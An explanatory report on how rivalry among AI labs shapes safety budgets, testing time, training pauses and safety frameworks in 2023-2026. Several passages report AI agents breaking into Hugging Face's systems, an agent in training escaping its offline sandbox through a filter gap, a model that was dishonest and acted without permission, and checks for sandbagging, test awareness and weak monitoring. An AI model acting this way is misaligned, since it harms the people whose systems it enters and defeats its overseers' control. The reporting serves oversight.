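The prize gap between the leading labs looks moderate in today's product markets. In the week to November 15, 2026, Anthropic received 58.7% of the token spending that Ramp recorded and OpenAI 37.2%, which would make second place worth about 63% of first. This measure is crude because the two companies differ in much more than timing. The effect of timing alone is probably smaller, since OpenAI started earlier and is now second.

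A moderate gap may still be enough to make labs rush. In the two-lab example at the start, each lab did better by rushing unless second place was worth about 90% of first. The numbers were invented, but the example shows that competition can discourage caution even when the market isn't winner-take-all.

Investors' valuations don't show how large the gap will become. In early December 2026, Anthropic was valued at about $1.4 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors might value the two similarly because they expect both to prosper, or because they expect one to take nearly everything and can't tell which.

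Some changes would shrink the gap. Sacra reports that tools for sending each request to a different model are becoming a standard feature of developer software, which makes switching even easier. Open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August, up from 13% in April, so customers are getting used to cheaper substitutes for routine work. Personal agents could widen the gap by making people reluctant to start again with a new supplier. A funding crisis at one of the leading labs could also widen it, because that lab's customers would need another supplier.

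Automated research could widen the gap the most, especially if labs kept their best research models to themselves and the lab with the most chips could also do the most research. The first sign might be a lag between the top two labs that grows with each generation of models. That hasn't happened in the public rankings, where none of the recent leads measured earlier reached four months. But those rankings leave out unreleased models, where such a lead would begin.

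## Safety budgets and testing time under competition

If a lab rushes by giving its safety researchers fewer chips, or by testing a model for two weeks instead of six, the change should appear in its compute logs or in the dates on its documents. Outsiders see little of this. A small budget or a short test also doesn't prove that competition led a lab to postpone safety work, because the lab might have made the same choice without rivals. A pattern of shorter tests whenever a competitor was about to launch would be much better evidence.

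### What labs spend on safety

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that 6% of the company's AI research and development compute went to safety work during one week in July. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) as examples of that work. The safety share was 12% in research that AI agents carried out. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

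Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of its total compute bill. If the July week was typical, safety research got roughly $360 million of that, or 4% of the company's total compute. Gan assumed 5% in his model, which is close for this one lab.

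One week is a short sample, though. If a big training run takes up half of a lab's research compute, safety's share jumps from 6% to 12% between the end of that run and the start of the next, even if the safety researchers' work doesn't change. A low share also doesn't necessarily mean that a lab is neglecting safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

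Figures for safety spending are harder to find. Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic did tell investors that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled staff, and that its returns were unclear.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that new safety monitoring would add about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20% applies only to the model activity that OpenAI monitors. If that activity used 30% of OpenAI's compute, monitoring it would add 6% to the company's total compute use.

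The monitoring system uses detectors that need little compute to scan a model's internal activity as it writes, and passes anything suspicious to AI agents that investigate further. OpenAI made the system compulsory for some kinds of training and testing after its agents broke into parts of the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July. So a lab may spend more on safety despite fierce competition, at least after an embarrassing accident.

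Figures on safety staffing are even scarcer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that OpenAI's group working on the dangers of artificial general intelligence had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. This is one person's estimate, and it is more than two years old.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured as of July 2023. Less than a year later both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team.

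About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise, and that its leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips even though the team was nowhere near its 20%. When Leike left, he also wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" (quoted in Wccftech). A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

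The promise was also vague. Quartz reported that, according to one of Fortune's sources, OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year for four years. OpenAI later maintained it was still honouring the commitment, and Sam Altman described it as covering safety work across the company, although the original announcement had tied it to the new team.

The words "secured to date" also limited the promise to the chips OpenAI had in 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the company's compute as the company grew. If OpenAI's compute has doubled every year since, the same amount would be 2.5% of the total by July 2026. If compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, it would be 0.3%. A pledge of a share of future compute would last longer.

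This is good evidence that a lab gave its safety researchers far less than it had promised, but weaker evidence that competition was the cause. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but a company with no competitors might also prefer products to research that earns nothing. Sutskever's vote to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023 may also have hurt his team's requests.

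| Lab and period | Figure | How it was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% of compute secured so far | Public promise |
| OpenAI, 2023–24 | 1–2% of compute for one safety team | New Yorker investigation |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 20% extra compute on monitored activity | Company estimate |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 6% of research and development compute | Company count over one week |

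The percentages are shares of different things, so nobody can use them to rank the two labs or tell whether safety's share has changed since 2023. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear to have published nothing comparable.

### From six months of testing to a few days

Labs rarely publish how long they test. The dates of their safety documents are easier to find:

| Release | Reported testing time | Safety documents |
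|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 14, 2023 | Six months | System card the same day |
| GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | One week for the most dangerous abilities | System card 12 weeks later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25, 2025 | Not published | Model card three weeks later |
| OpenAI's o3, April 16, 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | System card the same day |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | Not published | Sabotage report after six days, outside review after five weeks |
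| Anthropic's models as of July 15, 2026 | Not published | Risk report in August, outside reviews on October 20 and November 5 |

The six months for GPT-4 and the few days for o3 come from an April 2025 Financial Times report, which Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and City AM relayed. City AM quotes one tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities came to light only after two months, so a week of testing would not have revealed them. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

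The comparison probably exaggerates the drop in testing time. OpenAI spent the six months after training GPT-4 making the model safer as well as testing it. The few days refer to the time particular testers had with a later model, which other people may have tested for longer. A fair comparison would measure the same activity for both models, but no one outside OpenAI has the records to do that.

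The one-week figure for GPT-4o's testing comes from employees who spoke to the Washington Post. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It announced the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. The date looks chosen with a rival in mind, though companies also time launches this way for publicity.

A lab can also save time by dropping a test. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) describes how, within a week of the Financial Times report, OpenAI changed its framework to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI may have decided that the danger was smaller than it had thought, but the number of days spent testing wouldn't reveal a change to the framework.

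Outsiders can judge whether a safety document was late more easily than whether testing was too short, because anyone can check the dates. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o almost three months after the public began using the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card on the grounds that the version was "experimental", although anyone could use it. Neither delay shows that the tests themselves were late.

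Anthropic publishes risk reports, separately from its system cards, to argue that the danger of a catastrophe is low across all of its models. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered models in use in summer 2025 and came out that October together with METR's outside review. Outside reviews have since lagged behind the reports. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 is dated February 11, 2026, and METR (2026) published its review on March 12. METR's review of the automated-research section in another of Anthropic's February reports did not appear until May 8. Both reviews led Anthropic to revise its reports, but customers had been using the model for weeks or months by then.

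### Other reasons for shorter tests

Some tests are faster now. A lab can run thousands of automated tests at once and have another model grade the answers. Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by having a model grade a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts, which would take a person weeks to read.

Automation helps less when the test results may be unreliable. Anthropic described the sandbagging check as lightweight. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the company's release process was breaking down, though he agreed with the decision to release the model. Another test, of whether the model could time harmful actions strategically, did not draw out its full ability. Anthropic had less confidence in that result and had no alternative test. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice they are being tested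 more often than the company believes, a problem that repeating the same test won't fix.

Smaller steps between models are another good reason for shorter testing. GPT-4 was a big jump, and its testers had to invent many of the tests. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, a lab that releases a model every four months improves by fewer than five points each time, so it can reasonably reuse most of what it learned about the last model. But if the lab gives each new model only a light check because it closely resembles the one before, the small steps can add up to 14 points in a year without the lab having examined any model thoroughly.

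More frequent releases can also shorten the testing time per model without much reducing the total. A lab that releases one model a year and tests it for six months does 26 weeks of testing a year. If it instead releases six models and tests each for four weeks, it does 24 weeks, even though testing time per model has fallen by 85%.

This explanation doesn't rule out rivalry, because rivalry may be why labs release so often. Anthropic told investors that new models bring in usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* noted that the company launched Claude Opus 5.5 soon after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The launch also came not long after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic hurried Opus 5.5, since a lab needs months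 to develop a model.

A lab might also put off safety research because it expects AI to do the work more cheaply later. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. Anthropic's figures fit this idea, since safety gets twice as large a share of the compute in research done by agents. A lab with no rivals might make the same bet, but it could wait for the safety results before building anything more dangerous, which a lab in a race might be unable to do.

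### What insiders said in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*) and said his two former employers were focused on beating each other (PBS, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Jon Benton, who left Anthropic at around the same time, said AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", Business Standard reported.

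Coxon gave up his equity to leave, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he paid a high price to say this. He also said there was at times "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Hill and Stein found something similar among structural biologists, who thought losing a race was much worse than it was. If Coxon is right, labs may be taking risks to avoid a loss they have overestimated.

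His former colleagues did not all agree about the company. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, confirmed that people there believe AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He was describing how hard the problem is, and a lab with no competitors might have no plan either.

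David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn. In an essay quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that the companies were not "being nearly careful enough". Robinson emphasized culture and thought that new rules and laws alone would not be enough. If a weak safety culture is the main cause of the carelessness, it might persist even after the race eased.

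Amodei rejects the idea that Anthropic gives way whenever safety gets expensive. In reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, he cited the company's strict filters against biological misuse and its delay of Claude Mythos, among other choices. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing about the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these cost Anthropic a lot. But Calvin had also cited the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Someone who believes that will see keeping up with rivals as a safety measure, and could feel justified in postponing a particular piece of safety work to do so.

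This testimony is most useful for showing how people inside the labs explain their decisions, but it doesn't measure how many weeks of testing a lab gave up. People who resign in protest are probably more worried than those who stay, while those who stay have jobs and valuable shares to lose. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, and they said they feared the firings had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

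### METR's verdict on Anthropic

Outside reviewers have less at stake than the developer. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 20, 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much damage. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

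The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

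If METR is right, the lack of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence that labs have done enough safety work. A lab could fall a year behind on safety and see no harm, because its models would still be too weak to cause a disaster. The missing work would start to matter as the lab improved its models to compete with other labs.

On November 5, METR published a more thorough review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July 15. Outsiders learned of this possibility 16 weeks after that date. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in the meantime, and it released Fable 5.2 four days after the review.

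Anthropic's report also disclosed mistakes. In one, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*, AI agents had unrestricted and unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Rushing might make such mistakes more common, but so might running tens of thousands of agents at once.

### When competition pays for safety

Competition can also increase spending on safety. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei told Fortune companies want models they can easily control and understand, and that he attributed Anthropic's commercial success to its work on safety. Customers have strong reasons to care about safety. If an AI agent deletes a firm's files or lies about finishing a task, its developer will lose that firm's business and may lose a lawsuit. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because it was dishonest and acted without permission, faults that customers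 would have noticed.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates product accidents, which harm a company's customers, from accidents that harm other people. Trout argues that for product accidents and small risks, the market adds to the pressure that liability already puts on companies to be careful. It adds much less for catastrophes that mainly harm people who aren't customers. For example, if a criminal uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the lab.

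Liability also becomes a weaker incentive to prevent harm as the harm grows, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion could prevent a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion disaster. Preventing it is worth $10 billion to the world, but the lab can lose at most $1 trillion, so prevention is worth at most $1 billion to the lab. A rational board would turn down a safeguard that cost $2 billion, even though the benefit to the world would far exceed the cost.

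Trout sees further reasons why labs underinvest in preventing catastrophes. Rivals can copy the results of one lab's safety research without paying for it. A disaster at one lab would damage the reputation of the whole industry, so the lab that caused it would bear only part of that harm. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident. He proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks. He works for an AI insurance company, although the company did not fund the research.

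How much the market helps depends on whether ordinary and catastrophic faults have the same cause. If the flaw that could one day lead a model to seize control also makes it tell small lies today, a lab that trains out the lies to please its customers is working on both problems. But a model might behave well only while it is too weak to get away with behaving badly. Customers would be happy with that model, and the lab that made it would gain business despite the danger.

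### Could anyone isolate the effect of rivals?

No public record shows how much less safety work a lab does because it has competitors. Anthropic comes closest to addressing the question. When it published its compute figures, it wrote that it would expect them to shift if labs coordinated on pacing, which implies that its rivals' actions affect how it works. It did not estimate how much the figures would change or what would happen to safety's share.

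Better records may become available. In November 2026 four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, began working inside OpenAI to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic plans a similar arrangement. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs log every job run on their chips and let auditors check the logs. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even if a lab tried to cheat.

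That is accurate enough to catch a lab that secretly continues racing, which is what the proposal is for, but it may be too rough for measuring safety work. If the 6% is a share of all compute, the audit couldn't confirm that a lab like Anthropic had doubled its safety research from 4% to 8%. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. That makes sense for limiting the pace of capability research, but it would make safety budgets look smaller than they are.

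With dated records from a few dozen launches, an auditor could check whether labs tested for less time when a rival had just released a model or was about to. But the leading labs now always have a rival close behind, so there are no quiet periods for comparison. The last quiet period was around the time of GPT-4, which had the longest testing time on record and then led for about a year. That fits the idea that a lab with a long lead takes more care, but it is a single case, from a time when OpenAI was a much smaller company with a much less capable model.

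## Models held back and training runs postponed

Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back finished models and stopped training runs with competitors close behind, whereas in the two-lab example at the start, each lab rushes whatever its rival does. Some more detailed models of the race allow for such delays, because a lab may slow down if its lead is long enough or the danger is great enough. The real cases also give a rough idea of what a lab loses by delaying, though most of what outsiders know about them comes from the labs.

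### Two early delays

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. In March 2023, the company wrote in a statement of its views on safety that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. It launched Claude that month, once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. No outsider could check how good the 2022 model had been.

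In hindsight, Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back appears to have hurt it in the consumer market. ChatGPT went on to dominate that market for years, and Claude still had only about a tenth of it in May 2026. But Anthropic was small and little known, and might not have repeated ChatGPT's success even if it had launched first. It has since overtaken OpenAI among business customers, so the late start did it no lasting harm there.

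OpenAI seems to have lost little by testing GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The company launched ChatGPT with an older model in the meantime, and no rival matched GPT-4 for about a year after its release. OpenAI could probably have waited longer and still come first, though it couldn't have been sure of that at the time.

### Four months without Claude Mythos

Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from general release between February and June 2026 because the model was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. The wait ended with the public release of Fable 5, a model of the same class. According to Tech Trenches, a software blog sceptical of the labs' pauses, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay.

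The capability rankings make this plausible. On the July version of Epoch AI's index, the best public models in February scored about 156 and Fable 5 scored 161. At 14 points a year, that gap equals a little over four months of progress. OpenAI closed it sooner, in late April, when it released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3. If Mythos was already as good as Fable 5 in February, Anthropic could have released it then and been clearly ahead in public for two or three months. Instead, when Fable 5 went on sale, it was level with a model that OpenAI's customers had been using for more than a month.

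The lost sales are harder to estimate. Most teams on Vercel's gateway had cut back on the expensive Fable 5 by August, so an earlier launch might have earned Anthropic less than the model's ranking suggests.

The delay may not have slowed Anthropic's research. If its own researchers used Mythos while the public waited, as labs often do with unreleased models, the feedback loop continued. Fast followers also had four fewer months to learn from the model's output. By delaying a release, a lab can give up a commercial lead without slowing down in the race to automate research, the one that worries safety researchers most.

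Outsiders could confirm part of Anthropic's account. Selected partners had the model from April, and the jump in disclosed software flaws in June suggests that they used it. For the two months before that, Anthropic is the only source. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group also gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model.

### OpenAI paused twice

The two lengths reported for OpenAI's training pause in 2026, 11 days and a little over two weeks, refer to separate pauses. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, an Associated Press article of September 26, Condon (2026) described the halt then under way as OpenAI's second in three months. The Indian Express had reported the figure of a little over two weeks on September 14, before the second pause began.

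The first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Axios reported on July 30 that Altman had said the breach forced the company to pause training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, states that for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring.

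Some work stopped for much longer. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18 and, according to The Indian Express, in mid-September. On August 7 the company also paused some internal work on Astra, then unreleased, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's own policy had committed it to pausing development at that threshold. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued throughout.

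OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute. Even $15 million is less than three hours of OpenAI's recent operating losses, so the delay to its models presumably mattered far more than the compute.

OpenAI's rival Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in July, but *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) reported that both Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed break-ins by their models. A lab risks less by pausing when its competitors have similar problems to fix. Altman said on August 7 that Astra needed only "a little" longer, and when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it took first place on Epoch's index.

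The Hugging Face break-in slowed OpenAI, at least briefly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicted that a warning shot would not slow a race, but its argument applies to disasters that hurt every competitor equally. The break-in exposed specific faults that OpenAI could repair, and another break-in would have hurt OpenAI more than its rivals.

The second pause followed a smaller incident on September 20. An agent in training was looking for information about a person in what should have been an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI stopped that run and abandoned the model. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and retested its defences. OpenAI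 said it resumed on October 1, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The full pause may have been shorter than 11 days. In a later post on X, included in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI counted from September 20. But in its original report, OpenAI wrote that it had stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest. Condon places that decision a few hours after another OpenAI disclosure on September 25. If that timing is right, most of the work stopped for only five or six days.

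Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, in the middle of OpenAI's 11-day pause. OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, that the pause had a "real competitive cost". NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that OpenAI made such decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. If OpenAI assumed the other labs were less careful, it may have overestimated how much ground it was losing.

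The safety requirements that remain after the pauses could delay OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that these new requirements slow releases. Every model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before release. If the reviews added a week to each stage, they would delay every model, whereas an 11-day pause happens only once.

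Outsiders can check some of the work done during the second pause, though not its dates. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's maintainers later published a record of it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

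Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. Serious preventative controls still seemed to him to be missing, and the escape on September 20 suggests he was right about that.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed an accident, but Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said that his company's next delay did not. He had called for pacing in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On November 30, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an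 enormous amount of text.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted better protection for its model weights and stronger alignment before it trained anything larger. It had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay. He also wrote that Anthropic would wait beyond January if its security was still not good enough.

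The company had already disclosed a delay to investors in its share prospectus of October 26, which said it had "recently" decided to put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month", according to Tech Trenches. This is almost certainly the same delay, since six weeks is more than a month and the reasons overlap. The prospectus passage concerned the theft of model weights, and Amodei's essay also gave alignment as a reason. The essay presented the delay as an example of responsible behaviour, while the prospectus listed it among the risks of buying the shares, alongside a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

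Both descriptions can be true, since a precaution can be good for the public and bad for shareholders. But Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before the essay appeared, and before the training run was due to start, so readers who took the essay as news of a new sacrifice were mistaken.

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. It can use the model immediately for alignment, security and other safety research. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

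The wait should slow research only slightly at present, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 10% faster, waiting 14 days for it sets them back a little over a day. If it would double their speed, the wait sets them back a week. METR estimated that capabilities on well-specified tasks at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. That gain came from several generations of models, so a two-week wait for one new model probably sets researchers back well under a week. The delay would grow if the research feedback loop became stronger, which is also when a pause for safety research would be most useful.

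Competitors kept advancing while Anthropic waited. By November 17 OpenAI had a model roughly level with Fable 5.2, and a day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which quickly won spending from developers. The postponement did not cause Google's gains, because a training run due to begin in November would not have produced a model for customers by then. If the delay reduces Anthropic's sales, it will probably do so in 2027.

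### Did Anthropic give anything up?

Tech Trenches makes the fullest case that the postponement was mostly publicity. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins, and the company decides for itself when its security is good enough. Amodei also announced no outside check on the 14-day rule, and Anthropic decides which research counts as capabilities and which as safety. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing and Fable 5.2 ten days before the company's stock-market debut.

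Other sceptics question the labs' motives more generally. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, suggested in September that AI labs were emphasising security problems because they planned to sell security products. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, listed other possible reasons for the slowdown that summer. The labs might have wanted to cut spending before going public, or to shut out competitors, or they might have run out of computing power. If they were short of computing power, postponing a training run would cost a lab much less, because it could use the chips set aside for the run to serve paying customers. The delay might even raise its revenue for a few months.

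The prospectus is good evidence that some delay took place. Anthropic could face lawsuits for a false statement in it, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something. The legal risk didn't end with the share sale, because investors can also sue a listed company over false public statements by its chief executive. The law discourages lies, but it doesn't stop a company from measuring a delay from a generous starting date, or from giving safety as the reason for a delay it also wanted on other grounds.

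The staff transfers are better evidence that Anthropic gave something up by delaying. An engineer who moves to security work is no longer improving the next model, and well over a hundred people would know if the transfers had not happened. Independent evaluators may soon be able to confirm more, since Anthropic has begun giving them access similar to an employee's. They could check the training schedule and see which jobs used a new model during its first 14 days, then publish what they found if Anthropic let them.

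The argument from the share price is the weakest part of the sceptics' case. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, which Tech Trenches takes as a sign that investors did not think the six-week delay would hurt the company. But the blog notes that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, so index funds had to buy them. The prospectus had also disclosed the delay before the shares began trading. Anyone who thought the delay would hurt the company could already have paid less for the shares, so a price change on the day of the essay can't show how much harm it did.

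### The price of a delay

At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the delays in 2026 are equivalent to these amounts of progress:

| Delay | Length | Equivalent progress | Public ranking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | About four months | 4.7 points | Fable 5 level with GPT-5.5 Pro |
| OpenAI, from July | Two weeks | 0.5 points | GPT-6 Astra first in September |
| OpenAI, from September | Up to 11 days | 0.4 points | GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level for first in November |
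| Anthropic's pretraining | At least six weeks | 1.6 points | Not yet known |

The short pauses had too small an effect to show up in a public ranking, where the error bars span about ten points. The Mythos delay lasted slightly longer than any recent lead measured earlier, and by its end Anthropic had no public lead left. A lab can apparently pause for a few weeks without losing its place, but four months is enough for a rival to catch up.

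These estimates assume a complete stop, and none of the labs stopped completely. OpenAI kept running smaller experiments, and Anthropic's researchers could presumably still use Mythos, so the true loss of progress could be smaller. It could also be larger if a late training run delays everything that depends on it, or if progress is now faster than 14 points a year. At twice that pace, a six-week delay would mean a loss of 3.2 points.

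Gan's model gives another rough estimate. If three labs are level and one falls six weeks behind, its chance of winning the final prize drops from 33% to 31%. With companies worth more than a trillion dollars, even two percentage points could be worth more than many years of a lab's safety spending. The losses from repeated delays would also add up unless rivals delayed too.

A delay that attracts good researchers may make up for part of what the developer loses by waiting. Amodei writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies become more interested in the practice once candidates tell them so. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but he has an obvious interest in describing its choices that way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,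 takes a more mixed view. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice.

Nobody can calculate the average cost of a delay from these cases, because the labs chose when to wait and which delays to publicise. Suppose a lab's safety staff ask for a month's delay on ten occasions, and the cost rises in equal steps from $100 million to $1 billion. If managers agree only when the cost is $300 million or less, the public hears about three delays with an average cost of $200 million. The average for all ten requests is $550 million, but the seven that managers refused leave no public record.

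Self-reporting can also inflate the figures. A lab that wants credit for restraint may exaggerate what it gave up, or describe an ordinary engineering delay as a safety measure. No one can correct for this bias without knowing how often labs do either.

Delays that a lab did not choose would be a fairer test of how much it loses by waiting. The US government's request that OpenAI withhold GPT-5.6 might have provided such a test. But export controls were holding back Anthropic's best models at around the same time, so the episode can't show how much OpenAI would have lost by being the only one to wait.

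## Pledges and rules that depend on what rivals do

The leading labs' safety rules reflect a fear of losing ground to rivals. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and each has reserved the right to do less if other developers do less. These clauses suggest that the companies expect they may not keep their standards if rivals lower theirs.

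### Safeguards that can fall with a rival's

In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's.

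80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* summarizes this rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." This captures the incentive but omits the rule's conditions, which are stricter than the summary suggests. The conditions are easier to meet for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already plan cyberattacks with a rival's unprotected model, a second such model may add little risk. But each model that might escape its developer's control is a new danger, even if other companies have already built one.

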